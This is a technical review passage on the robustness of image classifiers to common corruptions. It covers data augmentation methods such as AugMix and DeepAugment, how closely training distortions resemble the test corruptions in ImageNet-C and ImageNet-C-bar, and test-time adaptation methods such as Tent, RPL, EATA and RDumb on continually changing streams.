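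*Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization* (2023) uses group DRO, invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation (which penalises differences in loss between environments) as baselines for corrupted images. It argues that domain-generalization methods can't be applied directly to this problem, because corruption introduces neither a domain shift nor a spurious correlation. Ye and colleagues would count unfamiliar noise as a shift, but they too found invariant risk minimization no better than plain training on such shifts.

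A brief search found no scores on the full ImageNet-C for group DRO, invariant risk minimization or their label-free variants, so these methods can't be ranked against the others here. Such scores may well exist, especially from 2025 and 2026. The closest available result is for Learning from Failure on the nine-class version.

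## Data augmentation, and its overlap with the test corruptions

AugMix, which did slightly better than CrossNorm and SelfNorm together, is one of a group of augmentation methods that train the network on distorted images. This is the most direct way to get a good ImageNet-C score, but it also makes the score harder to interpret. A distortion that the rules allow can look very much like a test corruption, so a network may do well because it has already seen similar damage, and it may cope no better than before with other kinds.

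### How AugMix builds its training images

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that combines simple image operations at random. They include rotating the image, shifting it, posterizing it (reducing the number of colour levels) and solarizing it (inverting the bright pixels). To avoid overlap with ImageNet-C, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues left out changes of contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and they used no noise or blur. For each training photograph $x$, the method works as follows:

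1. Pick one to three operations at random, each with a random strength, and apply them one after another. This sequence is a chain.
2. Make three such chains, each starting from the original photograph.
3. Average the three results, using random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1.
4. Blend that average with the original photograph in a random proportion $m$:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

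5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to get a second altered version of the same photograph.

A long chain of operations can make a photograph unrecognisable. Blending the result with the original limits this, and the random chains and weights still produce a great variety of images.

The network then classifies the original and both altered versions, which gives three sets of class probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The training loss is

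$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2), \qquad \text{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2} \text{KL}\left[p_j \,\|\, M\right], \qquad M = \frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $y$ the correct label, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero when the three predictions agree, and it reaches its maximum, $\log 3$, when the network is certain of a different class each time. Only the prediction for the original photograph is compared with the label. The altered versions affect training through the second term, which penalises the network for changing its prediction when the image changes.

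In an ablation on CIFAR-10-C, standard training had an average error of 26.9% on corrupted images. Applying one random chain to each image lowered it to 17.0%, and adding the Jensen-Shannon term lowered it to 14.7%. Mixing several chains without that term gave 13.1%, and the full method, which combines both, gave 11.2%. Most of the improvement comes from the random chains, while mixing and the Jensen-Shannon term each lower the error by a few more points.

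On ImageNet, the AugMix model trained for 180 epochs on three versions of each photograph. The paper reports 180 epochs only for AugMix and AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for good combinations of operations. Longer training could therefore explain part of AugMix's advantage over the other methods.

### DeepAugment and PRIME

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced DeepAugment in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. It passes an image through a neural network that normally returns a similar image, but randomly changes the network's weights and the signals passing between its layers. These changes include setting some values to zero, reversing their sign, or blurring them with an extra convolution. The paper used two networks, CAE, which compresses and reconstructs images, and EDSR, which increases their resolution. The output still shows the same object, but with odd colours,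 smears and textures that would be hard to produce with standard image operations.

The method distorts the whole training set once with each of its two networks and stores the results. The classifier then trains on the clean photographs and both distorted copies, which triples the number of training images.

A network's original purpose is a poor guide to which corruptions its distorted images will help with. Distorting images with EDSR alone lowered the corruption error for pixelation from 77 to 46, which seems natural for a network built to add detail to coarse images. But CAE, the compression network, did not help with JPEG compression, where the error went from 77 to 78.

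Choosing the distortions at random may be important. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) used the same two networks but chose the distortions to harm the classifier as much as possible. Without any other augmentation, these distortions lowered mCE from 82.4 to 79.6 with EDSR and raised it to 86.4 with CAE. Random distortions had done much better, lowering mCE from 76.7 to 64.0 with EDSR and 67.0 with CAE, though the training set-ups differed.

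*PRIME* (2021) starts from a general mathematical model of image corruptions and draws random transformations of three types from it. Spectral transformations strengthen or weaken coarse and fine detail, spatial ones warp the image, and colour ones change its colours. The method then mixes the results, as AugMix does. The paper's ablations indicate that both the mixing and the diversity of the basic transformations are essential, and that AugMix lacks this diversity. The paper's objection to DeepAugment is practical: it is hard to analyse and hard to run during training. The paper claims that PRIME beats earlier methods used on their own, but not that it beats DeepAugment and AugMix combined.

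### Where the gains come from

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested AugMix, DeepAugment and their combination on ResNet-50. They also trained a network on images with speckle noise, one of ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions. The table's mean accuracies and its accuracy gains for each group of corruptions are calculated from the published corruption errors and AlexNet's error rates. Gains are in percentage points, and brightness counts as a weather corruption.

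| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Mean corrupted accuracy (%) | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 76.7 | 39 | – | – | – | – |
| Speckle noise | 75.8 | 68.3 | 46 | +28 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 65.3 | 48 | +13 | +11 | +4 | +9 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 60.4 | 53 | +30 | +10 | +9 | +10 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 53.6 | 58 | +33 | +20 | +11 | +16 |

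These results confirm the scores of 65.3 for AugMix and 76.7 for standard training on an archived ImageNet-C leaderboard. The AugMix paper reports 68.4 and 80.6. Tang and colleagues give the same two numbers, which explains why their baseline looked so weak. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also got 80.6 for a plain ResNet-50 with a different codebase, so the software used for training and testing can apparently change mCE by about four points. AugMix lowers mCE by a similar amount in both sets of results, 11.4 points here and 12.2 in the AugMix paper.

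The speckle-noise network's mCE is one point lower than the 69.3 that Geirhos and colleagues reached by training on stylised and ordinary images together, but this average is misleading. About three quarters of the network's improvement over the standard network comes from the three noise corruptions, which closely resemble speckle noise, and it is hardly better on the other corruptions.

DeepAugment also gains most on noise, which makes up a fifth of the benchmark but contributes about 44% of DeepAugment's gain. AugMix's gains are more even, and are smallest on weather. Among the blurs, AugMix gains 15 points on motion blur and 13 on zoom blur, but only 8 or 9 on defocus and frosted glass. AugMix has no blur operation, but some of its images look blurred because it blends a photograph with shifted copies of itself. The edges then appear several times side by side, much as they do when a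 camera moves during the exposure.

The two methods work well together, particularly on blur, where their combined gain is almost the sum of the separate ones. On a larger network, ResNeXt-101, the combination lowered mCE from 66.7 to 44.5. On ResNet-50, its clean accuracy is about one point lower than with DeepAugment alone.

### Measuring how similar a distortion is to a corruption

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked whether this kind of resemblance explains why augmentation methods succeed. They argued that excluding the test corruptions by name is not enough if the training images can still look the same as the corrupted test images.

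To compare two image transformations, they needed a measure of what each does to images in general. They took a network trained without special augmentation and used its last hidden layer, which turns an image into a list of features $\hat f(x)$. A transformation $t$ is then described by the average change it causes in those features:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

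Two transformations are similar if they change the features in similar ways, even if their code has nothing in common.

An augmentation method produces many different transformations, so the comparison needs one more step. The obvious choice is to compare the average augmentation with the average corruption, but Mintun and colleagues showed in a small experiment why this fails. They trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily. The networks' error stayed low until the share was almost zero, because a few noisy examples were enough to learn from. They therefore measured the distance from the corruption to the closest augmentation in a large sample $A$:

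$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|.$$

They call this the minimal sample distance. It is small if the method even occasionally produces something like the corruption.

For the main test, they took the nine basic operations used in AugMix, five geometric and four that change colours, and treated each of the 512 possible subsets as an augmentation scheme. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each scheme and compared its error on each corruption with the scheme's distance to that corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption usually had lower error on it. The correlation was strongest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), and weak for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression (0.27 to 0.35).

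Solarizing an image creates scattered bright pixels, as impulse noise does, and including it in augmentation schemes brought them closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur. Including horizontal shifts brought them closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, was close to the noise corruptions, and also to the frosted-glass corruption because frosted glass shuffles neighbouring pixels.

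A correlation over 512 schemes doesn't prove that similarity causes the gain, but another experiment comes closer to a controlled test. Mintun and colleagues generated 100,000 AugMix transformations and trained networks only on selected ones. Training on about 100 of those most similar to the test corruptions was enough to beat ordinary AugMix, though by at most about one point. Networks trained on the least similar ones did about five points worse than ordinary AugMix. All of these transformations came from the same method, so they differed mainly in how closely they resembled the test corruptions.

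### ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance to the test matters this much, a method's advantage should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They started with 30 new corruptions, adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online, and assembled 100,000 possible sets of ten. For a normally trained network, the average error on each set had to be within one point of that on ImageNet-C. They then measured how far each set was from ImageNet-C in their feature space, and kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance.

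The ten corruptions are blue noise, plasma noise, brown noise, Perlin noise (a cloud-like pattern), single-frequency noise, concentric sine waves, a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, sparkles, inverse sparkles, and the rippling distortion of light refracted by water. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection procedure before looking at any augmentation method's scores, so they did not pick the corruptions to make these methods fail.

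The next table shows how many percentage points each method lowered a ResNet-50's error, from baselines of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. ANT trains on noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible. The last two columns are calculated from the published errors.

| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share remaining (%) | Gain on C-bar without blue noise |
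|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65 | 0.6 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33 | 0.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13 | 0.3 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60 | 3.0 |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41 | 0.6 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58 | 4.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55 | 6.7 |

Every method lost part of its advantage on ImageNet-C-bar, but some lost much more than others. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are almost level on ImageNet-C, but AugMix's gain on ImageNet-C-bar is nearly five times Patch Gaussian's.

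Even the reduced gains probably overstate the robustness of some methods. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and suspect that their measure failed to detect this. Every method beat the baseline on blue noise, ANT by 33 points. When blue noise is excluded, AutoAugment, Stylized-ImageNet, Patch Gaussian and ANT are within a point of the baseline. DeepAugment and AugMix keep a real advantage, but it varies by corruption. Together they lowered the error on single-frequency noise by 31 points and on inverse sparkles by only about two.

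Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to things other than data augmentation, such as their architecture or more training data. Two had about the same error on both sets, within about a point, and the other three had error two to three points lower on ImageNet-C-bar, so the new corruptions are not simply harder. One weakness of the comparison is that ANT and the two DeepAugment networks were already trained for their original papers, with different training settings and only one run each.

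Stylized-ImageNet lost two thirds of its gain, although stylised photographs do not look much like any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mostly helps against damage to fine detail, which is less common in the new set. If so, the loss has a different cause from Patch Gaussian's. It still counts against the idea that training on stylised images makes a network robust in general. The papers that introduced ReBias and permuted AdaIN predate ImageNet-C-bar, so they do not report whether their smaller gains survive such a change.

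### Simulated damage and real damage

ImageNet-C-bar is as artificial as ImageNet-C, and a method could fail on its sine waves and still help with real photographs. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr to test this. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error on these photographs from 58.7% to 51.7%, the best result of any method they tried. They concluded that ImageNet-C does track robustness to real damage, which Taori and colleagues had doubted.

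The gains were smaller on real blur than on simulated blur. The same combination lowered the average error on ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs by 20 points, but only about a third as much on real blur. AugMix alone lowered the error by 11 points on simulated blur and four on real blur. ResNet-152, a larger network with ordinary training, lowered it by only seven points on simulated blur but matched AugMix's four points on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate is uncertain by about 1.6 points, so these ratios are rough, but they suggest that augmentation improves scores on simulated blur more than it improves recognition of blurry photographs.

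Mintun and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sides. Robustness to simulated corruptions should carry over only to real ones that look similar, and the two papers used different simulated and real images.

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) tries to make the simulation more realistic by using each object's distance from the camera. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a badly focused lens blurs either the foreground or the background. ImageNet photographs don't come with distances, so the method estimates them with the neural network MiDaS. The resulting test set is called ImageNet-3DCC.

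### When overlap is a problem

Whether resemblance to the test corruptions is a fault depends on what the score is used to show. Someone building a camera system for foggy roads has every reason to train it on fog. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* recommends its corruptions for training as well as testing because they are likely to occur in practice. *PRIME* likewise presents its method as a ready-made recipe for fields with little data, such as medical imaging. For these purposes, it is an advantage for a method to resemble the expected damage, and the speckle-noise network would be a sensible choice for a camera with a noisy sensor.

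The objection applies to a different claim, that a method makes networks robust to corruptions nobody anticipated. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to test this kind of robustness, and a high score is poor evidence of it if the augmentations resemble the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues compare this to ordinary machine learning, with the augmentations as the training set and the corruptions as the test set. Both sets are then tiny, with around ten basic operations in several of the methods and 15 corruptions in the test. They propose separate validation and test corruptions that look different from each other. They consider ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions too similar to the other 15 for this purpose.

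Researchers who introduce a debiasing method usually make the second claim, that the network has learned better features rather than trained on similar corruptions. They could reasonably object to a comparison with Patch Gaussian on ImageNet-C. The objection is much weaker against AugMix and DeepAugment, which keep more than half of their gains on the dissimilar corruptions. Combined, the two methods gain 9.4 points on those corruptions, more than Stylized-ImageNet gains on ImageNet-C itself.

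### Suppress and Diversify

A recent method tries to add to augmentation by changing the network's first filters. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, began by measuring how much each internal feature changes when the image is corrupted:

$$D = \frac{\|z - \hat z\|}{\|x - h(x)\|},$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $h(x)$ the corrupted one, and $z$ and $\hat z$ the feature's values for the two. A low $D$ means that the feature is stable. In a ResNet-18, stable features were common in the early layers and became rarer in later ones. When they switched off half of the first-stage filters, the network lost less accuracy to corruption if the remaining half was the stable one.

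Their method applies this during training:

1. In the first five epochs, compare the first-stage filters' responses to clean images and to versions with altered contrast and added noise. Keep the most stable set of filters found so far, with a preference for later epochs, when filters have learned more.
2. Discard the less stable half of that set. Replace it with altered copies of the stable half, made by shuffling the filters' channels and then flipping or transposing them.
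3. Freeze these filters and train the rest of the network as usual.

The method adds negligible computation, and the trained network runs at the same speed. The main experiments use all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table shows results for ResNet-50 without and with the method. Each mCE is relative to AlexNet's errors on the same test set, so numbers in different columns aren't comparable.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-C-bar mCE | ImageNet-3DCC mCE |
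|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7 → 74.5 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 | 73.2 → 71.3 |
| AugMix | 76.2 → 74.9 | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 | 70.3 → 68.3 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 → 75.3 | 70.3 → 67.7 | 75.5 → 75.7 | 67.5 → 66.3 |
| Mixup | 76.7 → 74.9 | 71.7 → 68.1 | 71.4 → 71.1 | 70.1 → 68.8 |
| Modern recipe | 80.7 → 79.5 | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 | 62.3 → 60.9 |

The modern recipe combines several augmentations with 600 epochs of training. On top of AugMix, the method lowers mCE by 4.7 on ImageNet-C and by 2.0 on ImageNet-3DCC, but raises it slightly on ImageNet-C-bar. It also lowers clean accuracy by more than a point in every row. Yang and colleagues report the average mCE over these test sets and a fourth. Because this average improves in every case, it does not reveal the lack of progress on the dissimilar corruptions.

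Overlap could explain this pattern. The method selects its filters using altered contrast and added noise, and both resemble test corruptions. With the modern recipe, about four fifths of the improvement on ImageNet-C came from the three noise corruptions and pixelation, while snow, fog and brightness got worse. But selecting the filters with other distortions also worked. On ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 32.9% to 34.9% with contrast and noise, and to 33.8% with solarizing alone. Training with eight random seeds gave accuracies from 34.2% to 37.6%, so the gain is consistent but its size is uncertain.

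The AugMix baseline is also much weaker than the original, with an mCE of 72.8 instead of 65.3. Yang and colleagues trained for 90 epochs, half as many as in the AugMix paper, and used the standard PyTorch module, which probably leaves out the Jensen-Shannon loss. Even with their method added, this version of AugMix has a higher mCE than the original. These results don't show whether the method would improve a fully trained AugMix network, or one trained with DeepAugment.

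In a smaller set of experiments on ImageNet-100, a version with 100 classes, newer architectures showed modest gains. On the corrupted images, where lower scores are better, MambaOut improved the most, from 60.0 to 57.6. A small vision transformer went from 76.2 to 76.1, and EfficientFormer got worse, from 73.7 to 74.4.

Yang and colleagues also compare their method with other recent ones by mean accuracy on ImageNet-C. Their baseline gets 39.2%, and their method raises this to 42.7%, or 46.3% with strong augmentation. DAMP, a 2024 method that randomly rescales the network's weights during training, gets 41.4%, and a 2025 method that keeps changing which connections the network uses gets 38.7%. Yang and colleagues took these last two figures from the original papers, so the baselines may differ. All of these results are below the 48% that the original AugMix gets on ResNet-50, and well below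 the 58% that DeepAugment and AugMix get together.

ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional backbone from 2022, has an mCE of 53.6 with the modern recipe, the same as ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix. Its clean accuracy is higher, at 84.0% compared with 75.8%. Suppress and Diversify lowers ConvNeXt-base's mCE to 50.7 but also reduces its clean accuracy to 82.9%.

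## Adapting the model to the corrupted images at test time

Augmentation and debiasing are applied before testing, and the network's weights then stay fixed. Test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled test images to adjust the network. An adapted ResNet-50 with standard training can reach a lower mCE than an unadapted ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. However, the gain depends heavily on how the test images arrive, and after adapting on some long streams, the network classifies almost no images correctly.

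### Re-estimating the normalization statistics

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, changed only the averages and variances stored in a network's batch normalization layers. For each feature map, such a layer computes

$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $z$ is the incoming signal and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the stored mean and standard deviation.

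On clean photographs, the rescaled signals have a mean near zero and a variance near one, and the later layers have learned to work with signals in that range. A corruption can shift the signals outside this range. Noise may make filters for fine detail respond across the whole image, while fog weakens the response of filters that detect edges. The stored values then no longer match the signals, so each layer passes badly scaled signals to the next.

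The remedy is to measure the statistics again on the corrupted images and blend them with the stored ones:

$$w = \frac{n}{N+n}, \qquad \bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2 .$$

Here $s$ marks the training statistics, $t$ marks the statistics of the test images, and $w$ is the weight given to the test statistics. This weight depends on the number of test images, $n$, and on $N$, the number of images the training statistics count as. With $N=16$, the training statistics keep 16/17 of the weight when there is one test image and two thirds when there are eight.

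Blending the training statistics with those of the test batch matters most for small batches, whose own statistics are unreliable. With $N=0$, which ignores the training statistics, ResNet-50 needed batches of about eight images to do better than the unadapted model. With blending, a single image lowered mCE from 76.7 to 71.4, and batches of 32 to 64 images achieved most of the remaining gain.

The table shows the results for ResNet-50 with different kinds of training.

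| Training | mCE, fixed | mCE, 8 images | mCE, full adaptation | Accuracy, fixed (%) | Accuracy, full adaptation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 | 39.2 | 50.7 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 45.2 | 53.1 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 61.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 64.5 |

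"Full adaptation" uses all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity for the standard network, but batches of 4,096 for the others. This difference in sample size probably matters little, since the gains level off early. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* found a similar improvement with a small sample of images, which raised the standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%.

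AugMix is 9.1 points more accurate than standard training both before and after adaptation, so its gain adds to the gain from adaptation. The advantage of stylised training shrinks from 6.0 points to 2.4 with adaptation. Stylisation with AdaIN changes the averages and spreads of feature maps, so it may mostly teach a network to tolerate the kind of shift that re-estimation removes. The same comparison would be a useful test for ReBias and the other debiasing methods.

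Schneider and colleagues concluded that corrupted images still contain the features a network relies on, because correcting the scale of those features recovers so much accuracy. This agrees with Mummadi and colleagues' experiment with frozen filters, and Schneider and colleagues' network had no labelled corrupted images to learn from. The result also weakens the case for debiasing as a remedy for corruption, because much of the problem seems to be badly scaled features rather than the wrong ones.

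### When re-estimation doesn't help

Re-estimating the batch normalization statistics works only if the images in a batch have the same kind of corruption. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all the corruptions and severities together, ResNet-50's error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. On ImageNet-A, whose photographs are hard to classify but not corrupted, the error stayed above 99%.

Networks without batch normalization have no stored statistics to correct. A ResNet-50 with group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image, had an mCE of 72.4. That is better than the standard network's 76.7 without adaptation but far worse than its 62.2 with adaptation. Adaptation also did not help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The mCE of a ResNeXt-101 went from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3.

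The order of the classes could also affect accuracy. A batch's statistics depend on what the images show as well as how they are corrupted, so if 64 pictures of fish arrive in a row, re-estimating the statistics may remove some of the information that distinguishes fish from other animals. Tests on shuffled images can't detect this problem.

### Tent and entropy minimization

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, combine re-estimation with a small amount of training. The training signal is the entropy of the network's own predictions,

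$$H(\hat y) = -\sum_c p(\hat y_c)\log p(\hat y_c),$$

where $p(\hat y_c)$ is the probability it gives to class $c$. An even choice between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because predictions with lower entropy are more often correct. For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the normalization statistics from the batch, without using the stored ones.
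2. Classify the images.
3. Adjust the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ that each normalization layer applies after rescaling, in the direction that lowers the entropy of the predictions.
4. Use the adjusted network for the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. The other parameters stay fixed, which limits how far the network can drift from what it learned in training.

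With ResNet-50, the average error across all five severities was 49.9% for re-estimation alone, 44.0% for Tent, and 51.7% for AugMix without adaptation. Tent's error fell to 42.3% when the network adapted to all the images of a corruption and then classified them again.

Lower entropy doesn't guarantee correct answers, because a network that is wrong most of the time can become more confident in its mistakes. When Wang and colleagues adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

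Batch size also matters because, with only one image, a network can reduce the entropy to zero by giving all the probability to the class it first predicted. Tent therefore optimises shared parameters over whole batches. MEMO adapts to a single image by making several augmented copies of it and minimising the entropy of their average prediction.

### Training on the network's own labels

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* replaces the entropy loss with a classification loss on labels that the network produces itself. A "teacher" copy of the network labels each image with its most probable class, and a "student" copy trains on that label as if it were true. Some of these pseudo-labels are wrong, and ordinary cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on images where the student disagrees with the label. Robust pseudo-labelling (RPL) therefore uses generalized cross-entropy,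 which reduces the damage from wrong labels by giving less weight to hard examples. Learning from Failure uses the same loss to make its biased network learn mainly from easy examples.

The mCEs in the next table come from this paper, except the two re-estimation results for networks trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which come from Schneider and colleagues. Entropy minimization and RPL both include re-estimation.

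| Network | Fixed | Re-estimation | Entropy minimization | RPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 66.6 | 56.8 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 34.8 |
| ResNeXt-101, 3.5 billion images | 51.7 | 51.8 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2, 300 million extra images | 28.3 | – | 23.0 | 22.0 |

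The benefit of augmentation shrinks as adaptation gets stronger. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together lowers the mCE of a ResNet-50 by 23.1 points without adaptation, but by only 8.8 points when the networks trained with and without them both adapt with RPL. Self-learning also helps the Instagram-trained ResNeXt, which re-estimation did not improve.

These networks may make several passes over the test images. The learning rate and the number of passes were tuned on the four extra corruptions, whereas the original Tent used one pass and one learning rate. This tuning probably explains why entropy minimization reaches 51.6 here, compared with 53.5 for the original Tent. It was also necessary, because both entropy minimization and RPL collapsed after too many passes.

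Which parameters are adapted matters as much as the loss. On the four extra corruptions, adapting only ResNet-50's last layer lowered mCE from 69.5 to 60.2, while adapting all the weights lowered it to 51.5 and adapting only the scales and shifts lowered it to 48.9. Kirichenko and colleagues' results similarly suggested that changing the last layer is the wrong way to correct for these corruptions. For ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, adapting all the weights worked best. With another self-training objective, it lowered mCE from 62.3 to 43.5, compared with 51.8 for the scales and shifts.

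Adaptation also does harm that mCE doesn't measure. Adapting a ResNet-50 with RPL to corruptions at severity 5 lowered its accuracy on clean images from 74.2% to 69.8%, even with the normalization statistics set for clean images again. Calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 2.3% to 10.6% over all severities. (The paper lists identical calibration figures for RPL and entropy minimization at every severity, so one row is probably a copying mistake.) *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency with Tent on CIFAR-10-C, where calibration error tripled during adaptation to Gaussian noise.

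### Leaving out unreliable images

If wrong predictions are the problem, one remedy is to learn only from images on which the network is probably right. EATA, the method that *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) introduced, leaves out images with high entropy because their gradients are unreliable. It also leaves out images that would add little new information. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, write the resulting loss as

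$$L = \mathbb{1}\big[\,|\cos(y_t,\bar y_{t-1})| < \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ H(y_t) < H_0\,\big]\; e^{\,H_0-H(y_t)}\,H(y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the prediction for the current image and $\bar y_{t-1}$ the average of the earlier predictions.

The threshold $H_0$ is $0.4\ln 1000$, or about 2.76, which is the entropy of an even choice among roughly 16 classes. The method skips any image whose prediction has higher entropy than this. Among the remaining images, the exponential factor gives more weight to confident predictions. The factor is 9.6 at an entropy of 0.5 and 1.3 at an entropy of 2.5.

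The cosine condition skips predictions that are similar to the average of earlier ones. If a stream contained mostly fish, the average would move closer to the predictions for fish, and further fish images would influence the updates less. This may partly protect against an unbalanced order of classes, although the normalization statistics would still come from batches of mostly fish.

EATA also penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for clean images. It identifies them with a few hundred unlabelled clean photographs, which the simpler methods don't need. With ResNet-50, EATA's mCE is 51.2. The self-learning paper claims that both of its methods do better, but in its table only RPL does.

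Later methods keep the entropy threshold and add other safeguards. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), SAR looks for a flat region of the entropy loss, where a small change to the weights barely changes the entropy. A single bad update should then do less harm. DeYO also tests whether the network is using the object's shape. It shuffles patches of each image and ignores the image if the prediction hardly changes.

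### From one corruption to a changing stream

Most of the results so far come from a favourable setting, in which the network adapts to one corruption at one severity, then returns to its original weights before the next. Many papers also test only severity 5, where a fixed ResNet-50 is 18.0% accurate, compared with 39.2% over all severities. RPL is a better method than re-estimation, even though its 45.4% accuracy at severity 5 is lower than the 50.7% for re-estimation over all severities.

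*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder setting, in which the corruption changes without warning and the network processes each batch once and never returns to its original weights. Mistakes in early pseudo-labels can lead to worse updates and further mistakes, and the network can lose what it learned in its original training.

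The usual test of this kind runs through the 15 corruptions at severity 5 one after another, 750,000 images in total. Press and colleagues suspected that this was too short and built Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), whose streams each have 7.5 million images. Every image has two corruptions, and over the stream one gradually fades out as the other grows stronger. The severities change in steps of 0.25 and are chosen to keep the accuracy of a fixed ResNet-50 near 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard).

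The table shows ResNet-50's average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 15 corruptions in sequence | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Re-estimation | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| RPL | 21.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| SLR | 12.4 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
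| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent, the best of the 2020 methods on single corruptions, does worse than no adaptation in every column. SLR, which modifies the entropy loss and rewards varied predictions, reached 53.1% at severity 5 when it adapted to each corruption separately, but it averages 12.4% on the same 15 corruptions in sequence.

The length of the test also matters. EATA without its penalty looks safe on the shorter sequence, with 43.8% accuracy, but falls to 1.1% on CCC-Medium. CoTTA too ends up less accurate than the fixed network on CCC, even though it resets 0.1% of its weights to their original values at every step. Re-estimation never falls below the fixed network there, presumably because it computes new statistics for every batch and carries nothing over.

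Press and colleagues analysed a small model with one normalization layer and one linear layer. With some kinds of noise, entropy minimization first improved the model's accuracy and then made it collapse, while the weights kept growing. The weights also grew in a real network, but they grew rapidly only after accuracy had collapsed, so rapid growth can't be used as an early warning.

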